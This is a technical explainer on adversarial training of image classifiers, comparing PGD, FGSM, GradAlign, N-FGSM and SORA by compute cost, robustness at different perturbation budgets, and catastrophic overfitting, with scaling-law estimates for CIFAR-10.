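Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss of clean accuracy with an example that has one strong feature and many weak ones. Addepalli and colleagues work through the same example and conclude that attacks on a robust model tend to change the correct label, while attacks on an ordinary one don't. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a small change to the weak features, which doesn't affect a person's judgment because people look at the strong feature. A robust network has also learned to use the strong feature, so the attacker can fool it only by altering that feature, which changes what the person sees too.

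The difference in robustness between their models may also explain why Addepalli and colleagues could treat 8/255 as safe for CIFAR-10 labels when Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid pictures at the same budget. The best CIFAR-10 model of Addepalli and colleagues classified 58% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, and that of Bartoldson and colleagues 74%. A picture's ε* doesn't depend on the model, but an attack on a less robust model can usually succeed with meaningless changes that leave the correct label the same.

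The same thing can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse perturbed by the 10-step attack they used in training, with the usual budget of 8/255. It looks like something between a horse and a dog, but the network is still trained to label it a horse. They give only this example and don't estimate how common such images are. If these images become more common as the network becomes more robust, a budget that was safe at the start of training may produce wrong labels by the end.

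## Whether a larger budget makes training examples costlier to generate

With a fixed number of attack steps, such as ten steps of PGD, generating a training example takes the same amount of computation whether the projection limits the change in each colour value to 4/255, 16/255 or any other ε. A larger budget requires more computation only if the attack needs more steps to find changes that are close to the worst possible.

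### Counting the cost of PGD

Each PGD step needs a forward pass, which runs the picture through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The weight update then needs one more of each. Training with PGD-10, which takes 10 steps, therefore uses 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, while ordinary training uses one of each.

This doesn't make it 11 times as expensive, because the backward passes differ. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a whole iteration costs about three forward passes. An attack needs the gradient for the picture but not for the weights, which roughly halves the cost of its backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost of their own training this way. They use PGD-10 with the TRADES loss:

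| Part of one training iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean prediction, which the attack tries to move away from | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Predictions on the clean and attacked pictures, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass over both versions, for the weight update | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by 3 gives nine times the cost of ordinary training. The method of Mądry and colleagues is a little cheaper because it uses only the attacked pictures for the update. By the same count, K steps of PGD make training

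$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

times as expensive as ordinary training. That is 1.7 times for one step, 2.3 for two, 7.7 for ten and 14.3 for twenty.

### How many steps a larger budget needs

A colour value may start at one edge of the budget and have to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. K steps of size α can cover that distance only if Kα is at least 2ε. With steps of 2/255, this takes 8 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 16 at 16/255. Going from 8 to 16 steps increases the computation required from 6.3 to 11.7 times that of ordinary training.

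An attack that starts from the original picture has to cover only ε, so it can use half as many steps as one that starts from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, show that this distance matters in practice. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with two attack steps. With steps of 4/255 and a random start, many colour values couldn't reach the edge of the allowed range, and robust accuracy was 45.1%. Doubling the step size raised it to 48.1%. Keeping the smaller steps but starting from the original picture gave 48.4%.

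A larger budget can be covered with longer steps instead of more steps. For their PGD-10 training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the step size to a fifth of the budget ε, so that ten steps exactly span the range from −ε to ε. The steps are 1.6/255 long at a budget of 8/255 and 3.2/255 long at 16/255, and both budgets require the same amount of computation. However, longer steps follow the loss less closely.

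Some researchers use more steps at larger budgets. In *ExGrad*, a paper on combining gradients from clean and attacked pictures, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained with two steps at 4/255 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Balaji and colleagues used 30 steps on ImageNet at a fixed budget of 16/255. By the formula above, training takes 2.3 times as much computation as usual with two steps and 21 times as much with 30. Neither experiment shows that the larger budget needed 30 steps, though, since Balaji and colleagues may have wanted a strong attack.

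### Why a single step fails

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear across the whole budget, which becomes less likely as ε grows. To test how large the budget can be before nonlinearity ruins training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, with five runs each. They then attacked each network with 50-step PGD at the budget used to train it. FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Starting the step from a random point, which Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed earlier in 2020, extended the limit to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

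This sudden failure is called catastrophic overfitting. In a run of FGSM training at 8/255, it happened around the 23rd of 30 passes over the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been a good substitute for PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the similarity between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

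The network has learned to withstand only the attack it trains on. In *SORA*, a collapsed network trained with FGSM at 8/255 classified 91% of pictures correctly under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38% at the smaller budget of 3/255. Under PGD, it classified almost none correctly at either budget. The loss is low at some distances from the original picture and high at others, so a single step can skip the distances where it is high.

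Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* that, after the collapse, FGSM changed most of the clean pictures that the network had misclassified into pictures that it classified correctly. Training on these changed pictures can't teach much robustness, because they are no longer adversarial.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the problem at a budget of 10/255 in a small network with one layer of four filters, which are small patterns that the network looks for across the picture. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, the similarity between gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure.

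### What the random start does

Wong, Rice and Kolter thought that the random start helped by making the training pictures more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit to smaller changes instead. After the step, the method cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, but changes that started in the direction opposite to the step often end up below the limit. With a budget of 8/255, the average change is about as large as a plain FGSM step of 7/255.

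They checked this by training with a plain step of 7/255, with no randomness. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with the random start, while a plain step of 8/255 gave 36.4%. They stopped all the runs before any collapse. In another test, they ran PGD-10 but pushed every colour value to one edge of the budget or the other, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy stayed at about 50.5%.

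If this is right, the random start can't help much at large budgets. It delays the collapse by making the training perturbations slightly smaller than the budget allows, and the developer would have to give up more of the budget as ε rises.

The limit of 9/255 also applies only to one combination of network, dataset and training length. When Gui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for longer with a random start at 8/255, it collapsed on the 91st pass over the data. In *SORA*, a WideResNet trained the same way at 8/255 had about 0% accuracy under PGD-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also got 0% at 8/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

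FGSM worked better on ImageNet. Without a random start, it succeeded at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, with robust accuracies of 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6%. With a random start at 6/255, the network collapsed after three passes, though this could be an accident because the runs took too much computing to repeat. A developer who trains at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 may well need only one step.

### Preventing the collapse

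The simplest precaution is to keep the version of the network from just before the collapse. At 16/255, random-start FGSM reached 22.2% robust accuracy this way, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 under the same stopping rule. Stopping early also often lowers clean accuracy a lot, because the network hasn't finished learning.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose a method called GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

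$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the picture and at its noisy version point in the same direction, so it encourages the network to keep the loss close to linear within the budget, as FGSM requires.

Free adversarial training, an older method, saves computation by using each backward pass both to take an attack step and to update the network. It can do this because a single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the picture and the weights. The method trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the attack can develop over several steps.

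The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. Each network faced attacks at its own training budget.

| Training method | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Free adversarial training | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
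| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% |

This is the best evidence that larger budgets need more computation. At 8/255, training with two steps comes within two points of training with ten. At 16/255, PGD-2's results varied enormously between runs because only some collapsed, so a developer who wants a dependable result needs the extra computation of more steps or GradAlign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't train with more than ten steps, so we can't tell from the table whether ten are enough at 16/255.

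GradAlign also slows training. It takes about three times as long as FGSM because the network has to differentiate through a gradient. PGD-2 should take only about 1.4 times as long as FGSM and does slightly better at 8/255, so GradAlign is worth the extra time only at budgets where PGD-2 is likely to collapse. It does seem dependable at those budgets, since the networks didn't collapse even at 32/255, although they classified only 23% of clean pictures correctly.

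### N-FGSM and SORA

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the collapse without extra passes. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget to the image, then takes one FGSM step of size ε. It doesn't clip the result to the budget.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that smaller changes prevent the collapse, because N-FGSM makes the changes larger. *SORA* argues that variety matters after all, because the network can't learn to have a low loss at only one distance if the size of the change keeps varying.

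The SORA method builds on this idea with a step size that adapts to the shape of the loss. Suppose g is the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The method computes

$$v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the step doesn't change the gradient, v is 1 and the method uses the maximum step of 2ε. If v falls to 0.5, the step shrinks to 0.04, or about 10/255. Each colour value then gets its own random step between 0 and α*. The weight update already computes nearly all of g′, so the measurement is almost free. To avoid a second attack, the method uses a running average of v from earlier batches to set the step for the next one.

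Comparing the two gradients also gives early warning of a collapse. In one run of FGSM training, their similarity began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly diverged about 50 batches later. A developer could train with one step most of the time and switch to PGD when the similarity starts to fall.

*SORA* compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at different training budgets. MultiGrad makes three noisy copies of each picture and changes only the colour values for which all three gradients have the same sign. ATAS takes smaller steps on pictures with large gradients.

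| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% | 83.9% |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 61.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% | 67.7% |

The first four columns give accuracy under PGD-10. The paper doesn't state the test budget, but it must be the same as the training budget. In a separate test, the SORA network trained at 8/255 scored 62.7% at 5/255 and 44.0% at 9/255, which fits a score of 48.6% at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 could hardly have scored 66.9% against an attack twice that size. The MultiGrad figure at 8/255 comes from the paper's main results, because the comparison across budgets mistakenly gives MultiGrad's AutoAttack score instead.

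All four methods look usable at 4/255 and 8/255, but only two still work at 16/255. A developer who tests a method that needs little computing only at the standard budget could easily miss that it fails at a larger one. N-FGSM and SORA are almost equal up to 12/255. At 16/255, N-FGSM scores two points higher on robustness, while SORA scores six points higher on clean-picture accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adaptive part of SORA made almost no difference because it chose the maximum step in all but a few early batches. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small pictures of tissue samples, where single-step methods collapse easily. There SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. But PGD-2 scored 40.8% and PGD-10 scored 50.7%, so adding a second step worked better than SORA's adaptive single step.

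### Single-step methods that exceed their budget

N-FGSM and SORA train on perturbations that can exceed their stated budget. With N-FGSM at 8/255, the noise can move a colour value by up to 16/255 and the step can add 8/255, for a total of 24/255. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 12/255. SORA can also reach 24/255, with a typical change of about 10/255 when it uses its maximum step.

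Much of this is random noise, which does less harm than an attack of the same size. Still, the maximum step in SORA behaves much like a training budget. With ε fixed at 8/255, raising the maximum from 1.5ε to 2.5ε increased accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.7% to 49.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 84.0% to 75.9%. Sridhar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained with larger budgets than they tested. Some of the apparent advantage of these methods over random-start FGSM may therefore come from training on larger changes. These methods also make many changes larger than 8/255, which matters if a developer chose that budget to keep the changes hard to see.

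### What the computation buys at 8/255

The next table combines the AutoAttack results in *SORA* for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the earlier compute estimates. Training lasted 30 passes over the data, except for free adversarial training, which made 10 passes and used each batch eight times. Compute is shown relative to 30 passes of ordinary training.

| Method | Cost | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
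|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 1.7 | 82.6% | 42.5% |
| N-FGSM | 1.7 | 79.1% | 44.0% |
| SORA | 1.7 | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| PGD-2 | 2.3 | 83.8% | 42.3% |
| Free adversarial training | 2.7 | 77.5% | 42.2% |
| GradAlign | about 5 | 82.4% | 42.5% |
| PGD-10 | 7.7 | 79.4% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 9 | 78.5% | 46.5% |

PGD-10 takes more than four times as much computation as N-FGSM and gains about two points of robust accuracy. That gain may not be worth the extra computation to someone training many networks on small pictures, but it may be to someone who trains a single network and cares about every successful attack. PGD-2 has the best clean accuracy in the table and about the same robustness as random-start FGSM.

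These figures count arithmetic operations, which can be a poor guide to training time. GradAlign needs only one more forward pass than FGSM, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown. Memory can also be the limit. *SORA* reports that ATAS needed more memory on Tiny ImageNet than the study's graphics card had.

The length of training can affect total computation more than the number of attack steps. Ye and colleagues train with PGD-10 for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, nearly seven times as long as the runs in the table. On a wide 34-layer network, their standard PGD training reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their own method reached 54.0%. Their method builds on AWP, a weight-perturbation method that scored 53.5%, and needs two more backward passes and three more forward passes per batch than AWP does.

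### Scaling up at a fixed budget

Far more computation can buy much more robustness at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs to measure how much. For the main experiments they used networks with 6 million to 316 million weights and trained them on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test pictures from the size of the network and the amount of data:

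$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good artificial pictures, the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. For a hundred times as much computation, the network should be roughly ten times as large and train on roughly ten times as many pictures.

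The law suggested that the best earlier network, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.7% under AutoAttack, was too large for the computation its developers had used. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more pictures, and it scored 71.6%. Their largest run used 500 million pictures and more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean pictures, a record in 2024.

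That is about 20 points higher than the best result of Ye and colleagues at the same test budget. They made 200 passes over 50,000 pictures, or 10 million training examples, a fiftieth as many as in the largest run. The networks and methods also differ, but a gap this large suggests that data and network size matter much more than the differences between training methods in the table above.

The same law predicts that further gains will take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% of the attacked pictures right, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match them. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available in 2024. The exact figure deserves little trust, because it is hundreds of millions of times the computation of their largest run. A better training method would also change the law. But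 the prediction makes it very unlikely that anyone will reach 90% just by running current methods for longer.

All of these runs used a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps, so the law can't predict how much compute training at 16/255 would take. Going from 10 to 20 steps with the TRADES loss raises the compute per iteration by 74%, from 27 forward passes to 47. That increase is small compared with the compute needed for larger networks and more data. A larger budget may require those too, since the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues learned nothing useful at a budget that larger ones could handle. If so, most of the extra compute for a larger ε would come from the size of the network and the dataset, and only a little from generating the training examples.
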